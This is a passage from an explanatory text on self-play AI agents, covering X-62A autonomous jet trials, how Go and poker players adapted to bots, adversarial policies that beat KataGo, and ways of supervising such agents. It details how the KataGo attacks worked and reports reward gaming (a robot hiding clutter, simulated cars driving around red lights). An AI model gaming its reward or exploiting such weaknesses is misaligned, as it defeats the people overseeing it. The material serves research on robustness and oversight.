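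### Have Remy: avoiding a missile

In the next major test, agents had to avoid a missile rather than beat another aircraft. Lockheed Martin and students at the Test Pilot School developed the agents in 2025 for a project called Have Remy. Aerospace America reports that Lockheed built dozens of agents and trained them in simplified simulations with domain randomisation. The best then moved on to more realistic simulators, and at least five flew the X-62A in about half a dozen flights that autumn.

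The incoming missile was simulated, although Defense One (2026) describes the onboard AI as detecting it. Computers sent the missile's movements to the agent, which tried to evade it in a real aircraft. The flights therefore tested whether the agents could control a real jet, not whether they could find a missile with real sensors.

Most of the manoeuvres looked familiar to the pilots, but one did not. James Wang, a flight test engineer in the front seat, recalled that an agent needed to turn left but banked right and pushed the nose down relative to the aircraft. The resulting wide outside turn lifted the crew out of their seats. A person would normally bank left and pull back on the stick. Wang called one of the flights "extremely nauseating". If the reward did not count the crew's discomfort, training would not have favoured the usual turn for being more comfortable.

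Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) says the agents transferred well from simulation to the aircraft in more than 100 test points. The project also tested software that monitors whether an agent behaves in the air as it did in simulation. Engineers could recreate an agent's in-flight behaviour in the simulator, change the agent and send an update to the aircraft within hours. But neither Lockheed nor the Air Force has published how often the agents avoided the missiles. The participants say the purpose was transfer, and that some scenarios were impossible to survive.

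Lockheed's account mentions billions of simulated missions but not self-play. A missile can follow a fixed guidance rule, so the agents would not have needed an opponent that learns. Have Remy is evidence that randomised simulation can prepare an agent for a real jet, but not that self-play can.

### Real sensors and ordinary F-16s

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, points out that the X-62A's tests had not yet included real sensors or uncooperative opponents. In April 2026, a project called HAVE HEAT tested an agent with a real infrared sensor. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* reports that the agent used live data from the sensor to intercept a T-38 jet 27 times over eight flights.

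This meant the agent lacked one of Falco's advantages, a perfect description of its target from a computer. But an intercept only requires the aircraft to reach a suitable attacking position. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) does not say whether the T-38 tried to escape, or whether the agent had trained by self-play. A separate project that month, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested stronger software limits on what an agent could do.

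DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent, supervised by a person, was flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet that engineers had modified for autonomous flight. The flights are part of the Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme, in which DARPA plans to study combat between several aircraft when each agent has only partial and uncertain information.

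## Playing against a self-play agent

Banger, the F-16 pilot who changed his tactics in his last fight against Falco, had only about ten minutes of combat to learn how Falco flew. Players of Go, poker and Generals.io have had much more time against similar opponents, so their games are better evidence of what people can learn from an agent and how to beat one.

### What surprise costs

Strong players prepare many of their replies before a game, such as the usual response to a corner sequence in Go or an opening bet in poker, and save their effort for positions they haven't seen. If an agent departs from the usual moves early, this preparation no longer applies. The person has to work out a reply during the game, while the agent has already trained on many similar positions by playing copies of itself.

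Familiar signals can also mislead. Diplomacy players ignored Diplodocus's German fleets because they didn't associate fleets with an attack. We can quantify the effect of such a habit in the simplified poker model used earlier to explain Libratus's bets. Suppose that weak players who bet twenty times the pot are bluffing 70% of the time. Calling wins 21 pots when they are bluffing and loses 20 when they aren't, so it gains 8.7 pots on average. A program's bet of the same size looks identical, but calling it gains nothing on average if the program bluffs in the right proportion, and loses 7.7 pots if it bluffs only 30% of the time.

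People also take longer to make unfamiliar decisions. Poker professionals could spend minutes responding to Libratus's largest bets, but a turn of Generals.io lasts half a second, so a person who hesitates for three seconds over a strange attack may lose six turns. Straka and colleagues ran their agent on a laptop without a graphics processor, and it typically needed 32 milliseconds to choose an action. Each side gets only one action per turn, so the agent can't use this speed to take extra actions.

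### What favours the opponent

Most agents stop learning when their developers deploy them. The weights stay fixed, so a plan that exploits a weakness today will still work next month. People can replay the agent's games, share what they find and try the same idea again. Libratus was a partial exception, because it revised some of its strategy overnight. Many agents choose their moves partly at random, which prevents an opponent from repeating a whole game exactly but doesn't remove the weakness.

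An opponent with a private copy of the agent has a much larger advantage, because they can play it millions of times without penalty for losing. Few people have used copies this way. Most have studied agents to get better at playing other people, and the best evidence of how well that works comes from Go.

### How Go players changed after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used a superhuman Go program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. If the program estimates a 52% chance of winning with its own choice and 49% with the human's, the human move is three percentage points worse. The comparison required 58 billion simulated game patterns.

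The team also recorded which moves were novel, meaning they had not appeared in earlier games. After superhuman programs arrived, professionals made significantly better decisions and played novel moves more often, and those moves became associated with better decisions. This doesn't prove that novelty caused the improvement. A player who studies with a program will probably play more novel moves and more good ones, even if novelty itself has no benefit.

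Another concern with using a program as the judge is that people who copy its moves will score well whether or not the moves help them. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) compares almost a million moves by the winners and losers of human games. The average gap between the human move and the program's choice was 3.43 for winners and 3.88 for losers. The difference is tiny for any one move, less than a tenth of a standard deviation, but it does link the program's grades to results between people.

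Copying still explains some of the change. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched a program's choices much more often since 2017, when such a program became publicly available. A copied move can be an improvement, but it is little evidence of how well the player would do in a position they had never seen the program play.

#### Did access to the programs matter?

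The timing suggests that practising with a program mattered more than watching AlphaGo win. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) studied the period around the release of a free Go program in early 2017. According to Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, the study found that move quality had been fairly stable until the release. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

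Bilalić and colleagues also describe a natural experiment with players in the Korean Army who had no access to the new programs. The soldiers did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This is stronger evidence than timing alone, although soldiers may also have had less time to practise.

#### How much did the openings change?

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, examined 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024 and found less upheaval than talk of an AI revolution would suggest. He classified each game by its first two moves. Players have used 256 such openings, after allowing for the board's symmetry, but the eight most common account for 90% of games. To measure how far the mix changed from one period to the next, he used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

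$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

Here *P* and *Q* are the shares of each opening in the two periods, and the result is zero if the shares are identical. The result jumped in 2018 and then fell back to its pre-AlphaGo level. Moves three to five showed a similar spike. No new families of openings appeared, and Beheim concludes that the change was modest and short-lived.

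However, this measure compares each year with the one before. If half of all players switched to a different opening in 2018 and never switched back, the divergence would be high in 2018 and zero in 2019. A return to low values therefore means only that openings stopped changing quickly, not that players went back to their old ones. The absence of new families is better evidence for Beheim's view.

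Beheim's findings are compatible with those of Shin and colleagues, because a game can begin in a standard way and contain a new move later. He notes that players have revised many well-known sequences based on programs' recommendations. In the interview reproduced by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver says that top players have adopted corner sequences from AlphaGo Zero.

#### More complicated positions

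Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, followed much more of each game, move by move through the first 200 moves. They used KataGo, the open-source self-play program, to estimate who would end up owning each point on the board. They then placed extra stones at random and recorded which groups and disputed areas changed together. These links form a network, and they call its largest eigenvalue tension. Tension is high when one move can affect many parts of the board at once.

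Tension in professional games was roughly level from 1980 to 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. AlphaGo therefore can't have started the rise. Cerioli and colleagues point to earlier search programs such as Crazy Stone, which appeared around 2006. The internet is another possible cause, because Beheim found that openings had been changing faster since it arrived.

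Beginners have the highest tension of any human group, because they start many local fights and leave them unresolved, so higher tension does not necessarily mean better play. Professionals' error rates rise through the late middle game as fights accumulate, while tournament programs' error rates seem to stay low. Professionals have apparently become more willing to play complicated positions, but they still play them worse than the programs do.

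Even so, people remain far weaker than the programs in an ordinary game. Beheim reports that no human Go player's Elo rating has passed 3,900, compared with 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. If the usual formula holds over so large a gap, a person rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

### What poker players took from bots

The four professionals who played Libratus could not catch up with it in 20 days, but what they learned was useful against other people. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Noam Brown says one of the main changes the professionals planned was to make very large bets more often. He says such bets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games, and that professionals now all train with bots.

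This account is plausible, but it comes from one of the program's creators and includes no figures. Nobody has published an analysis of professional poker hands comparable to the Go studies, so it is hard to separate Libratus's influence from that of the training programs that followed. It is also unclear how much of the strategy people can use, since Dong Kim doubted that a person could mix so many bet sizes correctly.

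### Two months on the Generals.io ladder

In Generals.io, the best players played against the agent directly many times. Straka and colleagues entered it on the public ladder from 8 April to 8 June 2026, using two accounts to collect games faster. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped this period. It won 946 of its 1,147 rated games (82.5%), and 69.6% of its games against people rated 100 or more.

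The weekly standings all come from one run, so they are not ten independent tests. To check them, the team recalculated everyone's rating from 173,776 games. The agent came first under every method, but the certainty depended on how much weight recent games received. When ratings reflected roughly the last 40 games, the agent led by 154 Elo points, and the estimated chance that another player was at least as strong was 0.3%. That chance rose to 25% when ratings reflected only about the last ten games.

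The agent also beat each of the two highest-rated people over a longer period, up to 20 September. It won 189 games and lost 67 against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, and won 32 and lost 18 against shimatetsu. The games against Mithraaaa are overwhelming evidence that the agent was the stronger player. The evidence from the shimatetsu games is weaker, since an equally matched player would win at least 32 of 50 games about 3% of the time.

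#### Did the two players improve?

The agent never changed, so any improvement by its opponents should have lowered its win rate. The available totals show no clear sign of this:

| Opponent | Agent's record during the two months | Agent's record afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mithraaaa | 184–65 (74%) | 5–2 (71%) |
| shimatetsu | 25–17 (60%) | 7–1 (88%) |

The later games are too few to settle the question, since a 5–2 record is consistent with a true win rate from about 29% to 96%. The totals also don't show whether Mithraaaa did better in the second hundred games than in the first, which would be a more useful comparison. Straka and colleagues have released the replays from the two months, so someone could make that comparison.

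The agent's lead over the next-best account in the standings grew from an average of about 6 rating points in the first five weeks to 15 in the last five. This is only weak evidence that nobody was catching up, because the displayed rating also rises as the site becomes more certain of a player's skill and falls when the player is inactive. Different people also held second place in different weeks.

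Mithraaaa still won about a quarter of the games against the agent. Some of those wins may have come from luck, because players can't see where the opposing general starts, and others may have exploited real weaknesses in the agent's play. To find out whether it has such weaknesses, researchers would need to train an adversarial policy against it, as another team did for Go.

### An attacker trained to beat KataGo

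Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, chose to attack KataGo because it was the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attacker could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but not the weights.

Training resembled AlphaZero's, but the attacker, which started from random weights, played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of a copy of itself. It learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. Its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary search assumes that the opponent will choose moves as the searching program would. The attacker could therefore pursue a plan that worked only if KataGo blundered.

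An untrained attacker would almost never beat KataGo, so it would have few wins to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore started by training the attacker against an older, weaker version. When its win rate passed a threshold, they switched to a later version or let KataGo search further ahead.

The first successful attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Go ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules that KataGo used, an area does not count as a player's territory if enemy stones remain in it, even if those stones are doomed. The attacker secured a small corner of its own and left a few such stones in KataGo's area. KataGo passed before capturing them, the attacker passed too, and the attacker won on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's.

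This trick depended on a detail of the rules. The team blocked it by preventing KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, then repeated the attack and found a more serious weakness.

#### The ring of stones

In Go, a player captures a group by occupying the last empty point next to it. The second attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones around some of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills the empty points next to it. KataGo's network apparently overestimates the ring's safety, so KataGo plays elsewhere until the attacker can capture the whole ring, and this capture usually decides the game.

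| Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| With passing fix | None | 100% |
| With passing fix | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original | 10 million | 72% |

The 97% figure comes from *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by some of the same researchers. They estimate that KataGo is already superhuman when it searches 64 positions per move, so even the opponent in the third row is very strong. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the game is otherwise even, a 97% win rate means KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 0.94 out of a possible 1.

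Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker also beat other superhuman Go programs that it had never trained against, so the weakness was not unique to KataGo.

#### Why amateurs beat the attacker

The attacker is a poor Go player. Its plan works only if the opponent ignores the danger to the ring, and a human amateur who sees the danger can save the ring or capture the stones inside it. Wang and colleagues confirmed that amateurs beat the attacker, even though the attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats both amateurs and professionals.

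This seems to conflict with the spinning-top account, which suggests that such cycles become less common among strong players in games like Go. The cycles may well be rare among players who are all trying to play well. But the attacker was a weak player trained to find one opponent's mistakes, so a sample of ordinary strong players would not include it.

Wang and colleagues report that human experts could also use the method without help from a computer and consistently beat superhuman programs. It takes only the kind of calculation experts usually do at the board, although a computer first found the weakness. Once the idea was public, online players discovered further arrangements of the ring.

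### Three defences and how they fared

Tseng and colleagues tested whether developers could remove the weakness.

As a first defence, KataGo's developer added hand-written positions containing rings to its training. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games started from these positions, and the developer later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting versions defended well against the original attacker. But when researchers trained that attacker further, it won 47% of games against a version from May 2023 and 65% against one from December 2023, with KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

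Another attacker beat the December version without using a ring. It induced KataGo to give up two stones for no reason, in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board prevented KataGo from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but fewer when KataGo searched more. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training. Researchers then trained another attacker, which formed a larger, longer ring. It won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

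The second defence repeated this contest automatically. Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. In each defensive round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the attacker and the rest were ordinary self-play. The attackers resemble the exploiters in AlphaStar's league, though KataGo faced one line of them instead of several.

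The final version of KataGo usually beat the attackers it had trained against, but the last of them still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 positions per move. A separate attacker, which had not taken part in the nine rounds, won 81% at 512 positions after training with less than 5% of the computing used for the defence. It had also learned to attack a ring, but its rings differed from the earlier ones in size, location and the stones inside them. People found these differences subtle and the new rings no harder to deal with, but KataGo had not learned a general rule that covered them all.

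For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network KataGo uses. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board, which might have explained KataGo's mistake, since a ring can stretch across much of the board. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program played at a professional level but still lost to ring attacks.

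That result makes self-play a more likely cause. A program that plays only opponents with its own habits may learn a way of judging groups that works in almost every game but fails on rings. Tseng and colleagues suggest this is the likely remaining explanation, but they haven't tested it by training an equally strong program in a completely different way.

KataGo has kept its standing despite these results. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* still called it the leading Go program in December 2025, and Cerioli and colleagues used it as their judge in October 2026. They checked its estimates against those of Leela Zero, which also learned by self-play. This check is useful for ordinary errors but weaker for rings, because self-play programs can share that weakness. The 2024 attacks don't show how the newest versions of KataGo would do.

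### Superhuman play and perfect play

A Go program can be better than every person and still make mistakes, but they are hard to identify because nobody knows the perfect move in most positions. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) therefore trained their own AlphaZero-style agents on two games for which a solver can calculate the best moves exactly, and checked each of the agents' moves against the solver.

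The first game was Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. The first player can always force a win, but only by starting in the middle column. The second was Chomp, in which players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses. The Chomp solver gives each position *s* a number

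$$g(s)=\operatorname{mex}\{\,g(s') : s' \text{ is reachable in one move}\,\}$$

where mex means the smallest whole number, starting from zero, that is not in the set. A player about to move from a position with *g* = 0 will lose against perfect play, so the winning strategy is always to leave the opponent in such a position.

In its sample games on square Chomp boards, the agent followed a winning strategy on every winning turn. The first player can win simply on these boards by taking the square diagonally next to the losing corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then copying each of the opponent's moves in the row or column the opponent didn't play in. Rectangular boards have no such easy pattern, and the agent did much worse on them. Kong and colleagues also trained a version that received the solver's best moves as extra training.

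| Game | Training | Games without a mistake | Best moves in full games | Best moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Self-play | 0 of 60 | 79% | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | With solver | 0 of 60 | 85% | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Self-play | 0 of 60 | 61% | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | With solver | 34 of 60 | 95% | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Self-play | 0 of 60 | 47% | 14 of 35 |
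| Chomp, 10×11 | With solver | 60 of 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 |

With self-play alone, the Connect Four agent made its first mistake by about the second move on average. On the rectangular Chomp boards, the agent's first move was a mistake in every game. The Connect Four solver ranks faster wins higher, so some of the Connect Four mistakes may only have delayed a win. Others were serious. In one sample game, the position changed repeatedly between winning, drawn and losing.

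Kong and colleagues compared their agent with a solver rather than with people, so they show that a strong self-play agent can be far from perfect, but not that theirs was superhuman. KataGo is a better example because it is clearly superhuman and still makes mistakes that an amateur can punish.

### Would more training cover the weak positions?

A defender of self-play could argue that these weaknesses involve rare positions and that a program will learn to handle them with more training. Some evidence supports this. Self-play removes many weaknesses that are easy to find, and training on rings stopped the original attack. Later attackers were also less successful, winning 56% of games against the May 2024 KataGo compared with 97% against the 2022 version, although the newer version was searching 16 times as many positions. Rings of this kind may hardly ever matter in ordinary games between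 people and KataGo.

How rare a position is depends on who chooses the moves. Suppose KataGo misplays a certain kind of ring of stones, and this decides one self-play game in 100,000. Learning to handle the ring would change KataGo's results against its copies by at most 0.001 percentage points, so training would do little to correct the mistake. But an attacker can steer nearly every game towards that ring. More self-play of the same kind will mainly improve KataGo's play in positions that already arise often between its copies.

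Developers can add the missing positions by hand, as KataGo's did, but results from 2024 suggest that the program learns the individual examples better than the general idea behind them. After nine rounds of attack and defence, a new attacker needed only a small fraction of the defender's computation to find another version of the ring. A person who understands why one ring is in danger can recognise the next without thousands more examples.

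The smaller games are a further problem for the reply, because rarity can't explain the agents' first mistakes there, which came near the start, in positions that occur in every game. The solver's lessons helped considerably, so the networks could play better than self-play had taught them to. But the agent that played 60 flawless games of 10×11 Chomp still chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 random positions. It had learned the line of play its own games followed more reliably than the rest of the game, and an opponent can choose to leave that line.

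Much longer training, or training against more varied opponents, might still solve the problem. Kong and colleagues evaluated only their final agents, so their results can't show how quickly the mistakes were disappearing. For KataGo, the most direct test would be to train a new attacker against a 2026 version and compare how much training it needs with how much the 2024 attackers needed. If the weakness came only from gaps in KataGo's training coverage, the new attacker should need much more.

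## Supervising a self-play agent

A supervisor, such as a safety pilot in the X-62A, has to judge an agent's actions as they happen and may have only a second or two to step in, whereas an attacker needs to find only one weakness and can play millions of games to look for it.

When the agent does something unfamiliar, it may have found a better strategy than people use. It may also be making a mistake, as KataGo does when it ignores a threatened ring of stones, or repeating something that worked only because of a flaw in the simulator. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimisation process produces both breakthroughs and exploits, so knowing how the agent learned an action isn't enough to tell which it is. Human experience isn't enough either, because both brilliant moves and blunders can break the rules people have learned, and some Go players thought AlphaGo's Move 37 was an operator's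 error.

### How many interventions would be mistaken

Suppose that 5% of an agent's unfamiliar actions are faults, including those that depend on simulator flaws. A supervisor stops 80% of the faults but also stops 20% of the sound actions. In 1,000 unfamiliar actions, the results are:

| | Stopped | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound actions | 190 | 760 | 950 |
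| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Of the 230 interventions, 190 are mistaken, or about 83%. If *q* is the share of faults, *d* the share of faults that the supervisor stops and *f* the share of sound actions that the supervisor stops, the mistaken share is

$$\frac{(1-q)f}{(1-q)f+qd}$$

This gets worse as the agent improves. If only 1% of unfamiliar actions are faults, the same supervisor is wrong in 96% of its interventions. If 5% are faults, it can stop only about 4% of the sound actions if half of its interventions are to be right.

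The supervisor is still useful, because 10 faults get through instead of 50. But a person who finds that most interventions were unnecessary may well intervene less often.

These rates are invented, and published measurements of them for people supervising self-play agents are hard to find. The nearest evidence concerns people judging agents in other ways. AlphaGo's developers could not tell at first whether Move 37 was good. Three Diplomacy experts disagreed sharply about one version of Diplodocus, though each saw different games. The X-62A's safety pilots did not have to take over during 21 early missions, so those missions don't show how many faults the pilots would have caught.

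### Judging by results

A supervisor can judge an action by its results instead of by how it looks. In a simulator, researchers can return to the position before the action and play on many times from there, half the time with the unfamiliar action and half with the usual one. If the true chances of winning are 52% and 50%, they need about 5,000 games with each action for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. This is practical for Generals.io but not for real jets, because no one can repeat the same pass 10,000 times.

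Researchers also need to test the agent in a second simulator or on the real machine, because an action that exploits a simulator flaw will do well in any test that contains the same flaw. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory calls it critical to fly the X-62A's agents to "validate the difference from the simulator to live flights".

Ruling out rare faults takes many tests. A team would need about 3,000 flights without a failure to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below one in 1,000. That result would apply only to the kinds of flight tested. KataGo's ordinary games, for example, showed little sign of its trouble with rings. If engineers retrain the agent, the earlier results may no longer apply.

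### Limits outside the policy

Engineers can also leave the strategy unchanged and restrict the harm it can do. A separate program checks each command and changes or blocks any that would break a limit, such as a minimum altitude. Because the program isn't part of the policy, training can't alter it.

For the control barrier functions in the X-62A's Guardrails software, engineers define a quantity *h* that is positive inside the limits and zero at the edge. In the simplest form, the software allows only commands that satisfy

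$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h$$

Suppose *h* is the height above a floor of 10,000 feet and α is 0.1 per second. At 12,000 feet, the aircraft may descend at up to 200 feet per second. At 10,500 feet it may descend at 50, and at the floor it may not descend at all. The agent can fly as strangely as it likes well above the floor and loses that freedom gradually as it gets closer. (An aircraft can't stop descending instantly, so a practical version also has to allow for the time it takes to level out.)

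This method makes the agent easier to change because the protection stays in place under a new policy. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the design of the X-62A's safety trip system sped up the tests in December 2022. An official on one of the programmes said the team could fly an agent, update it using the flight data and fly it again within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems. This is the team's own account, and the laboratory gives no figures for how often the system intervened.

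External limits work only if engineers can define them, sensors can measure the relevant quantities, and there is enough time to react. They don't prevent bad decisions within the limits. For example, the Tartu driving policy often made the car on the main road give way, which a limit on speed or distance would not prevent. Blocking one bad action can also leave others in place. The fix for KataGo's passing errors did not remove its weakness to rings of stones.

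A limit may also interfere with an agent trained without it. If the software blocks the second half of a manoeuvre, the agent can end up in a situation it has not learned to handle. Engineers can put the same limit in the training simulator, but the agent may then learn to fly right up to it and rely on the software to catch mistakes. A penalty for triggering the software would discourage this.

### Changing the reward or adding human data

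If supervisors can describe what they object to, engineers can change the reward and retrain the agent. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and might hide things under tables. A designer could add a penalty for misplaced objects, but only if someone notices the trick and the simulator can detect it. Fixing one trick also leaves others in place. After the Tartu team fixed the cars' impossible cornering, the cars still drove around red lights.

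Human-regularised self-play penalises departures from human behaviour in general, so nobody has to list the faults. But it also discourages good departures, and it can give poor guidance in situations that people have rarely faced.

A team that trains an agent on its supervisor's judgements, for example with a penalty for every action the supervisor stops, needs a separate test that the agent has not trained on. In the example above, 190 of the 230 penalties would fall on sound actions. If training removed every kind of action that the supervisor would stop, 770 actions would remain, 10 of them faults, so the fault rate would fall from 5% to 1.3%. But the supervisor would catch none of those 10 faults, and further training could make them more common if they earned reward.

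### Explaining the agent's choices

Supervising an agent would be easier if the supervisor could find the reason for an unfamiliar action in its network. The most detailed attempts to do this with a self-play agent come from chess, where researchers compared what AlphaZero had learned with what people know.

#### Human ideas inside AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether the network contained concepts such as king safety. A network processes a position in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. For each concept and layer, the researchers fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of those numbers that predicts the concept's value. For concepts with a numerical score, the fit minimises

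$$\sum\left(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_d+b-c\right)^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1$$

Here **z**ₔ is the list from layer *d*, *c* is the concept's value and **w** holds the weights. The last term pushes most weights to zero, so the probe uses only a few of the numbers in the list. The team fitted probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and usually tested them on another 30,000. The concepts included parts of the scoring function of Stockfish, the conventional chess engine, and 116 concepts that the team programmed itself.

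Probes could predict many of the concepts, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Accuracy often rose sharply after about 32,000 of the million training steps. AlphaZero's relative values for the pieces also moved close to those in chess books. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, looked at games between successive versions of AlphaZero before seeing these results. He described the same order of learning, with piece values first and king safety later.

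A successful probe doesn't show that AlphaZero uses the concept to choose moves. Early layers contained information about "imbalance", one of Stockfish's measures, but it contributed almost nothing to AlphaZero's evaluation of positions. The probes also covered only the network, not the search that picks the final move. Most of the patterns found in later layers, which are closer to the network's decision, remain unexplained. The method therefore works best on ideas that people already have, and an unfamiliar move may depend on these unexplained patterns.

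A mismatch with human concepts is not a reliable warning either. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe's prediction differed most from Stockfish's score. In all 12 where the probe was more favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. They suggest that the network was already allowing for the capture, which Stockfish leaves to its search, so the apparent errors were probably signs of looking ahead.

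AlphaZero developed different preferences in different training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known chess opening, people consider two of Black's replies about equally good. In two training runs, AlphaZero gave one reply a probability of more than 85%, and in two others it gave the alternative nearly 90% or more. A supervisor used to one agent can't assume that a retrained version will have the same habits.

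#### Teaching new ideas to four grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that people did not already have. They started with positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. For each, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search favoured with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a list of weights **v** that satisfied

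$$\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_t^{+}\ge\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_t^{-}\quad\text{for every step } t$$

where **z**⁺ and **z**⁻ are the network's internal numbers along the better and worse lines. Each **v** was a candidate concept, a pattern more strongly present in the line that AlphaZero preferred. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality runs the other way.

Fewer than two in 100 candidate concepts passed the next two tests. In the first, training on examples of the concept had to help an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero find the right moves in new examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. In the second, the concept had to fit AlphaZero's games better than games between people, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

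Four of the world's strongest grandmasters then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, without any description of the concepts, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
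|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The published table lists the last result as 7 of 15, but 7 of 16 fits both the table's reported gain of six percentage points and the 44% in an earlier version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues' *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). If 7 of 16 is correct, the four together went from 25% to 46%.

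Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small, because whole-number changes that fit those results would give at least 0.3. The gain is therefore less than three standard errors rather than seven, so the evidence that it wasn't due to chance is weaker than the reported error suggests.

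The cause of the gain is also uncertain. The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The researchers acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, and they call the study a proof of concept.

The 2023 version includes an example of failed learning with a concept that involved gaining space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in the first round but rejected its pawn advance in a later puzzle, expecting Black to keep the extra material. Grandmasters also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

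In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5, provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to e3. The detour prepares a line in which White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which leaves White better only if the pawn is on h6 and lost otherwise.

The study measured learning, not supervision. AlphaZero's move was always the correct answer, so a grandmaster could score well by trusting it more. To test whether explanations help supervisors, researchers would have to mix AlphaZero's surprising good moves with its mistakes and measure how often people stopped each. They would also need a time limit, since a safety pilot can't deliberate at length.

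### Predictability and advantage

Stopping unfamiliar actions makes an agent easier to predict but may remove the reason for using it. The earlier example can show when this is worthwhile. Suppose that a sound unfamiliar action gains one point over the usual action, and a fault costs *c* points. When the supervisor stops an action, the usual one replaces it, with no gain or loss. The totals for 1,000 unfamiliar actions are:

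| Cost of a fault (*c*) | Allow everything | Use the supervisor | Forbid everything unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 750 | 0 |
| 20 | −50 | 560 | 0 |
| 100 | −4,050 | −240 | 0 |

At these rates, the supervisor is the best choice when a fault does between about 5 and 76 times as much harm as a sound action does good, even though 83% of the interventions are mistaken. Allowing every action is better below that range, and forbidding every unfamiliar action is better above it. If taking over is risky, as it may be during a tight turn, the supervisor is less useful than the table indicates.

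Restrictions don't always make an agent perform much worse. Limiting Libratus to an earlier program's bet sizes made no detectable difference to its results against that program. In driving, 30 minutes of human data reduced at-fault collisions by two thirds, although trips took longer. Driving well includes being predictable, because other drivers need to know what a car will do.

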